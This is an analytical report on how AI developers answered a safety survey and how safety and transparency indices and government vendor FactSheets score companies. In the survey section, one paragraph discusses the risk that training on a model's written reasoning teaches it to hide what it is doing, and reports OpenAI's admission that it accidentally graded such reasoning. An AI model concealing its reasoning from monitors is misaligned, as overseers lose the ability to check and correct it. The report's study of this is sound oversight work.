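Anthropic answered the question about emergency measures by ticking "other" and directing readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework and Transparency Hub. Z.ai ticked all five measures. Z.ai's answer is easy to compare with other companies' answers but includes no evidence. Anthropic's documents may contain evidence, but readers have to search three sources to find out whether the company has held a drill.

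Another of Anthropic's links conflicts with the option it chose. On the plan for controlling AGI, the company picked "Yes, internally", which comes with a request to explain why the plan is unpublished. Instead of explaining, Anthropic linked to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the institute was able to read and cite. The company may have a fuller plan that it keeps private, or it may have chosen the wrong option.

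OpenAI answered the same question differently in 2025 and 2026 while citing much the same material. In summer 2025 it chose "Yes, internally" and linked to a page on its approach to safety and alignment. In 2026 it said that it had shared its plan publicly and linked to that page again, along with newer research. The main document was already public in 2025, but a reader who didn't compare the links could take the new answer as a step towards openness.

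Google DeepMind and Z.ai each skipped the other 15 whistleblowing questions by reporting "No changes since last year". This option is sensible for a survey that comes out twice a year, as long as the earlier answers are good and easy to find. But the 2026 table doesn't reproduce them, so readers have to look up the previous edition.

Companies in very different situations can also answer "No changes". The institute credited Google DeepMind in winter 2025 with sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. It advised Z.ai in both winter 2025 and summer 2026 to establish and publicise one. "No changes" therefore seems to mean that Google DeepMind still has a policy and that Z.ai still has none it has made known. The institute could avoid this ambiguity by copying last year's answers into the new form and asking companies to confirm or correct each one.

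### Blank answers

Many companies stopped answering when the questions became more detailed. Four companies said they had commissioned external tests, so the six follow-up questions could have produced 24 answers, but the published table has 15. The part on internal deployment has three questions and five respondents, but only six answers.

Google DeepMind did not answer the question about its technical safety research teams, although it clearly has people doing this work and the institute's reviewers consider its safety research record one of the three most substantial among the companies. It also left the question about a plan for AGI blank, and there readers have no similar reason to assume that the answer would have been favourable.

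Partial answers leave similar gaps. The institute asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team, and of the five respondents only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". Three larger companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, gave more impressive-sounding lists of teams or research areas but did not say how many people worked in them. Z.ai had declined to answer in summer 2025, calling the matter confidential, so it has become more open on this point. Its answer also shows that its team concentrates on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around the model's restrictions.

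Meta said that its whistleblowing policy was not public, but it similarly left out the reasons the institute had asked for. It replied that the policy was comprehensive, that all its personnel could read it and that its code of conduct contained a summary.

Anthropic and Meta both described their safety frameworks as "substantially implemented". Companies that choose that option are asked to say which elements are still missing and when they expect to complete them, but neither company did. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether what is missing is a minor procedure or an important safeguard.

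### An objection to the wording

OpenAI disputed one question, in which the institute listed seven forms of retaliation and asked which ones the company's whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI ticked none of them. It wrote that its policy forbids retaliation and that, "notwithstanding the way this question is worded", the law already treats dismissal, demotion and reduced pay as possible forms of it. It added that the policy expressly addresses harassment.

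The objection has some merit, because a short policy that bans all retaliation may protect staff as well as one with a long list, and a reviewer who counted ticks would mark it down unfairly. But employees deciding whether to speak up may not know the case law, and an explicit list would tell them what they are protected from. OpenAI's reply also omits three of the seven forms: exclusion from meetings or information, blacklisting within the industry, and legal action against the whistleblower. The last two could matter a lot to someone who expects to leave the company.

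An open objection is more useful to readers than a blank because it shows them the company's argument. It also gives the institute a reason to improve the question, which it could do by asking separately whether the policy bans retaliation in general and which forms it lists.

### Unflattering admissions

OpenAI made two of the most damaging admissions in the survey. The first was that staff across the company were using its model before external safety tests had finished. This matters because, as OpenAI said in its own comments on internal deployment, a sufficiently capable model could do harm without ever being released to the public.

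The institute also asked whether companies have a formal, written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities when tests put a model above the "unacceptable-risk" threshold in their own framework, even if they never release the model. OpenAI chose "No policy", as it had in summer 2025.

Google DeepMind's answer to that question sounds better than OpenAI's but may describe much the same position. Google DeepMind selected "other" and quoted its framework, under which the company "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That is weaker than a requirement, which is what the question was about. OpenAI looks worse in the table partly because it picked the plainest option.

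A company without such a policy may still have legal duties. According to the institute's summary of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But the law's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as injuries resulting from the theft of a model, so a worrying test result would not necessarily qualify.

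An answer that looks bad can also have a reasonable explanation. OpenAI said that before releasing GPT-5.5 it had done no task-specific fine-tuning, which means training a model to excel at a dangerous task to see how harmful it could become. It argued that outsiders cannot retrain GPT-5.5 this way because they lack access to its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Instead, it had tested versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. OpenAI did run fine-tuning tests on the biological and cyber capabilities of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. The explanation is plausible as long as nobody steals the weights of GPT-5.5.

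In a question about principles, the institute asked whether companies agreed that developers should be cautious about training that acts on a model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI agreed, and admitted in a comment that it had accidentally graded some of this reasoning while training models it later released. It said that it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had already published the case, so repeating it carried little risk. It did not tick a related principle, that companies should disclose how training acts on a model's reasoning, although it had just disclosed this case.

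In summer 2025, Z.ai, answering as Zhipu AI, told the institute that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. In 2026 it answered that it had not published one, which agrees with the institute's own findings. Unless the company withdrew a framework in between, its first answer was wrong and stayed in the published record for about a year.

A company that answers candidly can draw criticism it would have avoided by not answering. The institute's recommendations to OpenAI include evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad use and committing to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Both follow closely from what OpenAI had disclosed. No other respondent received the same advice about the timing of tests, although the table shows only one other answer to that question. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that leaving the question blank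 is safer.

### Errors in the published table

The institute's own form and table also make the answers harder to compare. In the part on external testing, the institute tells companies to answer for their most capable public model, but then lists models from the previous year, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The list has no model from Mistral, which the institute first graded in 2026.

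Most respondents evidently ignored the form's list of models. OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Anthropic linked to documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai did not name a model when it said it had commissioned no external tests. The form lists GLM-4.6 and the institute graded GLM-5, so Z.ai's answer could refer to either. In winter 2025 the institute had praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. The survey doesn't show whether Z.ai has since stopped commissioning outside tests or had only some of its models tested.

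A more serious mistake affects the question about changes after final testing. Google DeepMind's comment on Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in its own column and, it seems, in OpenAI's, where OpenAI's real answer is missing. Anyone who took the table literally would conclude that OpenAI had modified its model after testing. In summer 2025, OpenAI said "yes", it had released the same version, and then explained that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version and confirmed the automated results on the final one. Its 2026 answer may have been different.

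Another reply, which begins "Meta maintains a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy", appears to be in Anthropic's column. The mistake is easy to spot because the reply mentions Meta's safety framework and Chief AI Officer, but readers would not be able to see the same mistake in a one-word answer or a ticked option.

The possibility that an answer is in the wrong column matters for a question about employment agreements that might deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. Three companies completed this part of the survey, but the table has only two answers to the question. OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but do not restrict reports made internally or to regulators. The other answer, that the company includes no such restrictions, appears to be Anthropic's. If it is, Meta left the question blank. The institute's reviewers separately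 criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If the answer is instead Meta's, then Meta denied having such clauses and Anthropic left the question blank. The table alone is therefore not enough to support an accusation against either company.

The institute's report also disagrees with the survey in places:

- It says that OpenAI alone disclosed whether external tests came before or after broad internal deployment. The table contains a second answer, "Before", from another company.
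- It lists Google DeepMind's safety framework as still being implemented. The company's answer was "fully implemented".
- The printed lists of options omit some that companies chose, including "No changes since last year". For the question on testers' ties, the table prints no list of options.

A smaller problem is that the new numbering seems to have broken one of OpenAI's cross-references. When the institute asked which safeguards OpenAI requires for internal deployment, the company replied "See answer to Q24, above." In the institute's report, question 24 is about the timing of external tests. OpenAI seems to have meant the paragraphs under question 25, which would have been question 24 before the institute added a question.

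The survey is still useful despite these mistakes, because many answers include names, links or product descriptions that show who wrote them. The Future of Life Institute's discussion of the results also confirms both of OpenAI's main admissions. For a disputed answer, the individual response files linked from the institute's report are a safer source than the combined table. Checking each column against those files before publication would have caught the misplaced Gemini comment. The institute invites corrections by email.

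## Turning answers into scores and rankings

To rank companies, a rater has to turn answers such as "other" or "No changes since last year" into numbers. Raters of AI developers can ask experts for a grade, count the facts a company discloses, or use a rubric that gives partial credit for partial answers. These methods treat missing answers differently, so a company that ignores a questionnaire may get a low score from one rater and no score from another.

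### Expert judgement in the AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, benchmark results, news reports and its company survey. Seven reviewers then graded the companies: five university professors who work on AI, the director of an AI governance programme at Oxford, and the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

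Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. They read the evidence on a domain and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain, rather than grading each indicator. The institute provides a grading scale with absolute standards but sets no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a risk assessment grade mainly on a company's own tests while another gives the most weight to outside testing.

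The institute calculates the overall result as follows:

1. It converts each letter to a number on the US grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F.
2. It averages the reviewers' grades for a company within each domain.
3. It averages the company's six domain scores.

If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for governance, its governance score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.43. The published grades are below, with the number of indicators in each domain in brackets.

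| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
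| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66. The scores differ because the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds them only for the letter grades. It seems to round down every time, because all nine companies have a higher overall score than the average of their letter grades.

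This rounding can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in winter 2025 to a C now, which the institute marks with a downward arrow. But its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 points below the minimum for a C+, and elsewhere in the same report the institute calls 2.28 a C+. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is even less meaningful, since a slightly different opinion from one reviewer could have reversed it.

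The same reviewers grade all the companies in a domain, so a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade there and has little effect on the ranking. Comparing grades across domains is riskier. Existential safety has the lowest grades. Reviewers found no credible plans for controlling much more capable AI, but the domain may also have had stricter graders. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

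### Whether answering the survey raises a grade

Survey participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers gave all the indicators in a domain equal weight, participation would count for 1/10 × 1/6, or one sixtieth, of the overall score. Going from an F to an A+ on it would add 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points.

The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. The 1.25-point gap is about 17 times what participation could add directly under equal weights. Answers can also affect a grade indirectly by giving reviewers evidence on other indicators. Details of an unpublished whistleblowing policy, for example, can raise a grade, while OpenAI's admission about internal use may have lowered its grade.

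The gap mostly reflects which companies choose to answer. Four of the five respondents have published a safety framework, while xAI is the only non-respondent with one. The respondents also include the companies with the longest records of safety research. Z.ai, the fifth respondent, has no framework and scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba Cloud, which also has none and did not answer.

Changes in grades since winter 2025 do not isolate the effect of answering the survey. Meta answered for the first time and rose from D to D+, while xAI stopped answering and fell from D to F. But Meta had also published a more detailed framework and run more tests, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of minors. Reviewers also had two new indicators to consider, on safety incidents and military use. The institute could measure the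 effect of answering by having some reviewers grade a company without seeing its survey responses.

When a company says nothing, reviewers rely on whatever else is public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework but received a D- in that domain rather than an F, because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing general commitments. Reviewers also received a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not assume that a Chinese company with few published policies was under no obligations.

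### Counting disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second method is to ask many yes-or-no questions and add up the points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their flagship model. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. Of the 100 indicators, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

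Each indicator is worth one point. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing what its model cost to build, whatever the amount. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a figure. IBM estimated about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model.

Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. With yes-or-no scoring, some agreement is bound to happen by chance. The average score at this stage was about 31, and two people who said "yes" at random 31% of the time would agree on about 57% of decisions. The actual rate is well above that, which suggests the criteria are fairly clear.

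Companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures. They did this for an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points at this stage.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
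| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

### How the Stanford team handled missing reports

The team asked 23 companies to submit a report, and seven agreed. It used public information to write reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, received no score. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A company can therefore avoid a low score by not taking part, unless it is as prominent as Anthropic or xAI.

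For the six reports it wrote, the team searched company websites, model documentation and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent do the same search. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. The researchers did better on eight, and they had to check the agent's findings because some only looked relevant. With a manual search alone, companies would have lost some points because the researchers overlooked relevant material, and even the combined search may not have found everything.

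Within a report, refusing to disclose something generally earns no more than leaving the item blank. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 indicators. Google said it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators, and sometimes explained why, for instance that figures on computing power could help competitors. Companies that don't have the information are an exception. A developer that trains its model on rented computers can earn the point for energy use by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. Companies can usually also earn a point by making clear that a contract forbids disclosure.

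Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies writing their own reports can reveal facts no outsider could have found, and that companies that decline to write one may be more secretive in general. The first explanation fits the upstream domain especially well. Only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point on 59% of the upstream indicators, compared with 17% in the model domain and 22% in the downstream domain.

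To test the second explanation, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the full index, so general secrecy probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The test is rough because every company earned the point on two of the six indicators, and the other four may not be typical of the index.

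### Earlier editions and the fall in scores

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, scored ten companies from public information, and their average was 37. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports and the average rose to 58. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators that year, so the process itself increased transparency. In 2025 the average fell to 41, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

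Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from one of the institutes behind the Transparency Index, describes this as a decline in transparency. That is partly right, but the Transparency Index team also made the questions harder and scored a different group of companies. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for an incomplete description of its model's abilities. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

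Comparing individual companies removes some of these problems. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, but in 2024 it wrote its own report and chose an openly downloadable model, while in 2025 the team wrote the report and the model was closed. The clearest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing information they had given before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither gave this information for its 2025 model.

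### Rubrics with levels

A rubric with levels can distinguish a barely adequate answer from an excellent one, which a yes-or-no count cannot do. It is also more predictable than a panel because the levels are in writing. Kuehnert and colleagues used a rubric to judge vendors' FactSheets. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks against detailed criteria. In SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They adapted the criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries.

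An invented example shows how a weighted rubric works. Suppose a rater judges frameworks on three criteria, each with four levels from 0 to 3. For danger thresholds, the levels might be:

- 0: the framework has no threshold;
- 1: it describes a threshold in general terms;
- 2: it gives a measurable threshold;
- 3: it gives a measurable threshold and says what the company will do on reaching it.

The rater gives thresholds a weight of 3, outside audits a weight of 2 and a named risk officer a weight of 1. The score is the weighted average of the levels, each divided by the maximum of 3:

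score = Σ(weight × level / 3) / Σ(weight)

A company that reaches level 2 on thresholds, 0 on audits and 3 on the risk officer scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 50%. A yes-or-no rater would give it two points out of three (67%) if any mention of a topic counted, and one point (33%) if only a complete answer did.

Under this rubric, a company that says nothing about a criterion gets no credit for it. But a rubric for frameworks cannot sensibly score a company that has never published one. Stelling and colleagues compared only companies with frameworks, so readers could wrongly conclude that a company at the bottom of such a list is doing worse than one missing from it.

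### Whether the raters agree

The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index both cover eight of the same companies. If they ranked those companies very differently, readers would have to ask which index to believe.

| Company | Rank in AI Safety Index | Rank in Transparency Index | Difference, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
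| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For n companies, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. The two indexes rank these companies similarly, even though the Stanford team scored models from the first half of 2025 and the institute's evidence runs to June 2026. But with so few companies, one can change the result considerably; without DeepSeek, the correlation rises to 0.93.

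DeepSeek does better on transparency because the Stanford team gives it points for publishing its model's weights and describing its architecture and some of its computing resources. But DeepSeek scored nothing on monitoring its model after release or on helping customers reduce risks, and the institute's reviewers found little evidence of safety practices.

The overlap also excludes IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three companies that did best on transparency, because the institute does not grade them. A buyer choosing between IBM and Anthropic could learn from the Transparency Index that IBM discloses more, but could not use the AI Safety Index to compare them.

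SaferAI's ratings are not a fully independent check on the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute bases the index's safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's four categories and uses evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers decide the grades. The two raters could therefore agree simply because they read the same material.

The institute's grades in that domain give a rough idea of how companies do on SaferAI's categories when someone else scores them. The companies rank in nearly the same order as in the overall index, except that xAI moves up from seventh to fifth because it has published a framework. These grades correlate less closely with the Transparency Index, at about 0.71. xAI comes last of the eight on transparency, so a company can publish its plans for managing risk while revealing little else.

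### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which can differ between agencies for the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six major agencies and sorted their different methods into common categories to break down the disagreement. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (how a rater judges a company on each topic), 38% to scope (which topics the rater includes) and 6% to weight (how much each topic counts).

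Raters of AI companies may not disagree in the same proportions, but the three categories are useful for comparing them. They differ a lot in scope. The Stanford team asks about water use and the organisation chart, while the institute asks about military contracts and plans for controlling superhuman AI. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. A company could have excellent safety practices and still disagree with that policy.

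Mistral objected to the scope of the AI Safety Index after coming last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company said the institute's framework did not suit its approach of developing models that people can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

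Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has done neither. It also scored only 18 on the Transparency Index, where developers of open models tend to do better than others.

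Two raters can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact if they measure different things. The Stanford team gave OpenAI a point for naming the outside parties it had contracted to assess its model's risks, but the institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's payments to its testers limited their independence. The Stanford team also gave seven companies a point for disclosing the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable, while the institute's reviewers complained that such thresholds are rarely quantitative.

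Weights seem to matter much less. Every domain counts equally in the AI Safety Index. If the indicators within each domain also count equally, each of the four governance indicators is worth 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators is worth 1/60. Weighting each domain by its number of indicators would remove this difference. Averaging the published letter grades this way changes the order of only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were practically tied.

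Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company on particular topics. A similar effect could influence the institute's reviewers, who know the companies by reputation and may grade the same company in several domains. A reviewer who thinks that Anthropic is careful might give it the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous answer. Yes-or-no indicators leave less room for this, and the institute could reduce the problem by hiding company names where reviewers couldn't identify the company from the evidence.

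More data might not settle these disputes. In a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) notes that credit ratings have a single measurable outcome and ESG ratings do not. A credit agency can eventually see whether a borrower repaid. AI safety has some measurable outcomes, such as security breaches, but a rater cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a company's precautions were adequate.

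Standardising what companies disclose is more promising than making all raters use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against a single method for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. If raters of AI developers all received the same answers, they could still judge them differently, but readers would know that any disagreement came from judgement and not from missing information.

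### Whether scores reward disclosure over safety

A company can improve its Transparency Index score by publishing more, without making its models any safer, which is a common objection to such ratings. IBM reported risk test results between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better, and it would have earned the same point for worse results. The team also sent companies examples of good disclosures, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the examples' format. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

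They defend the index as a measure of transparency, which they consider necessary for holding companies accountable and reducing harm. They also tightened the indicators in 2025 so that companies would no longer get points for useless statements. The defence works as long as readers do not mistake the result for a safety score. The Brazilian magazine Exame made this distinction when it reported the results in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), and suggested that buyers use the index to decide what to ask their suppliers.

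The objection is more serious for the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute wants it to help the public tell real safety measures from "empty commitments". The institute concedes that companies control most of the evidence and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. In response, it chooses indicators on which it can find meaningful differences between companies, and uses investigative journalism and outside tests where they exist. For risk assessment, it asks reviewers to consider the tests a company has carried out rather than those it has promised.

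The published grades allow a partial check. Leaving out the information sharing domain changes the order only of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are nearly tied. But the other domains also depend on what companies disclose. The current harms domain is a better comparison because reviewers rely heavily on independent benchmarks and reported incidents there. In that domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still lead, but Meta falls from fourth place to joint sixth, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come within one step of OpenAI. Meta's overall position therefore seems to depend more on its policies and documents than on how its products have performed.

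Current harms are also an imperfect measure of safety. The institute treats good benchmark results as a minimum standard because the benchmarks miss harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. The results are also weak evidence of whether a company could control a far more capable model.

SaferAI faces a different version of the objection, because a company can write an impressive framework and then ignore it. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes a statement in which SaferAI says it rates companies' "risk management practices". But Stelling and colleagues tried to establish what the frameworks commit companies to, which may not be what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute reported in winter 2025 that its reviewers saw a persistent gap between companies' commitments and their actions.

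Stelling and colleagues in effect reply that the commitments matter because new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A vague promise is almost impossible to break, so a rating that rewards precise promises makes later checks easier. Companies can also weaken their promises, and a rating of an earlier framework would not reflect the change. The institute's 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from pledges to pause development.

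The scoring methods also give companies conflicting incentives about disclosure. A company that discloses an embarrassing fact can gain a point from the Stanford team but get a lower grade from the institute's reviewers. The institute could discourage companies from leaving questions blank by telling reviewers to treat an unexplained blank as the worst listed answer, as long as its form also had a "not applicable" option.

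## What vendors tell government buyers

Because the GovAI Coalition does not score FactSheets, each city or county has to judge vendors' answers for itself. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets to see how much an agency could learn from them. Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. More than half gave almost no useful information about training data, and more than half reported no performance results.

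### The AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition created the FactSheet because vendors were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and their use of data. The City of San José met this reluctance in 2023, according to the Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, and staff in other agencies had the same concerns. About 50 agencies met that November, and the Coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024 along with policy templates and an open letter. The Coalition now has over 600 member agencies, according to its *Join the Coalition* page. A vendor has more to lose by ignoring a form that hundreds of possible customers recognise than by ignoring one city's questions.

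The GovAI Coalition asks vendors to describe:

- what the system does, the field it is meant for, and its inputs and outputs;
- the type of model, its training and test data, and how often the vendor updates it;
- its performance, its biases, and the conditions in which it works well or badly;
- how users can monitor it, override its outputs and report problems;
- any study of its accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read it.

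Many of the boxes contain several questions. Under "Training Data", for example, the Coalition asks how the vendor trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained all the data legally.

Sources differ on how voluntary the form is. Kuehnert and colleagues report that vendors now have to complete it to join the GovAI Coalition or sell to member agencies. The Coalition says only that it encourages private-sector members to submit one. Either way, a vendor can satisfy the Coalition with a complete form that contains very little information.

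### How the researchers scored the answers

Kuehnert and colleagues collected FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine came from vendors, including chief executives and a marketing lead, and ten from public agencies, including privacy officers and procurement staff.

Two of the researchers scored the forms with a three-level rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) that covered four topics: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. For each topic, they considered only the boxes likely to contain relevant information and judged those answers together. They worked separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They describe their initial agreement as high but do not give a figure.

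In the TechBetter newsletter post *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan explains how vendors are scored on intended use. A vendor scores 1 if it gives no purpose or an unhelpfully broad one, and 2 if its description still leaves a wide range of possible functions. To score 3, it has to name both specific tasks and the uses that are inappropriate or untested.

The levels for training data are below, with a real answer for each:

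| Score | Standard | Example | FactSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information about the training data or how the vendor trained the system | A vendor of software that detects objects in city images said its staff had curated datasets "collected with proprietary methods", legally and to a standard above industry best practice | 22 |
| 2 | General information that lets a buyer draw inferences, but no specifics | A chatbot vendor said it trained on information that its government customers had already published on their websites | 10 |
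| 3 | Specific information about training methods and data | The vendor of a writing assistant said it trained on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts, after removing identifying details | 7 |

The weak answer addresses one of the four questions in the box, which is whether the vendor obtained its data legally. But a city still cannot tell what the images show or whether they come from streets like its own.

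A buyer can learn from the strong answer whose text the vendor uses and how it protects those people. The answer also suggests that the vendor does not train on text from business accounts, which an agency would want to confirm. But it omits the amount of text, its languages, and whether the product relies on another company's model. A score of 3 therefore means the vendor disclosed something specific, but a buyer may still have many questions.

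### What the vendors disclosed

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. Many clearly described a task, such as helping staff process permits or detecting urban blight. The other 23 vendors fell short of the top score, even though intended use is probably the easiest topic to explain and the most useful for selling the product.

Twenty-two vendors received the lowest score on training data. One wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Vendors with a middling score usually named the type of data but not its source. A company that sells permit-review software said it had trained on old project files from municipal permitting departments. A buyer would want to know which municipalities supplied the files, because software trained only on files from large cities might struggle with a small town's applications.

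The answers on performance were even less useful. Twenty-one vendors gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without a number. A few named standard metrics, such as word error rate (the proportion of words that speech recognition software gets wrong), but did not report their own results. The Coalition's form may contribute to this because it asks for the metrics, the current results and a way to monitor them in a single box, so a vendor that only names a metric has still answered part of the question.

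The remaining vendors gave some figures, but none of their answers on performance earned a 3. In one of the better answers, the vendor of a chatbot for office staff reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. It defined precision as giving answers that are correct and address the question. The vendor was unusually frank about missing its target but did not describe its test questions. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

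A buyer cannot conclude from these figures that the second product is better, because the vendors may have used tests of different difficulty. Suppose chatbot A correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, while chatbot B correctly answers 92% and 60%. If A's vendor tests it on 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, A scores 75%. If B's vendor uses 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, B scores about 89%. A city that relied on the two FactSheets would choose B, even though A is better on both kinds of question. Testing both products on the same public dataset would prevent this, but none of the vendors reported results on a public dataset.

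Some vendors reported business benefits, and one claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". But software can also save time by producing reports that nobody has checked properly. Vendors rarely included tests that would reveal a product's limitations or potential harms.

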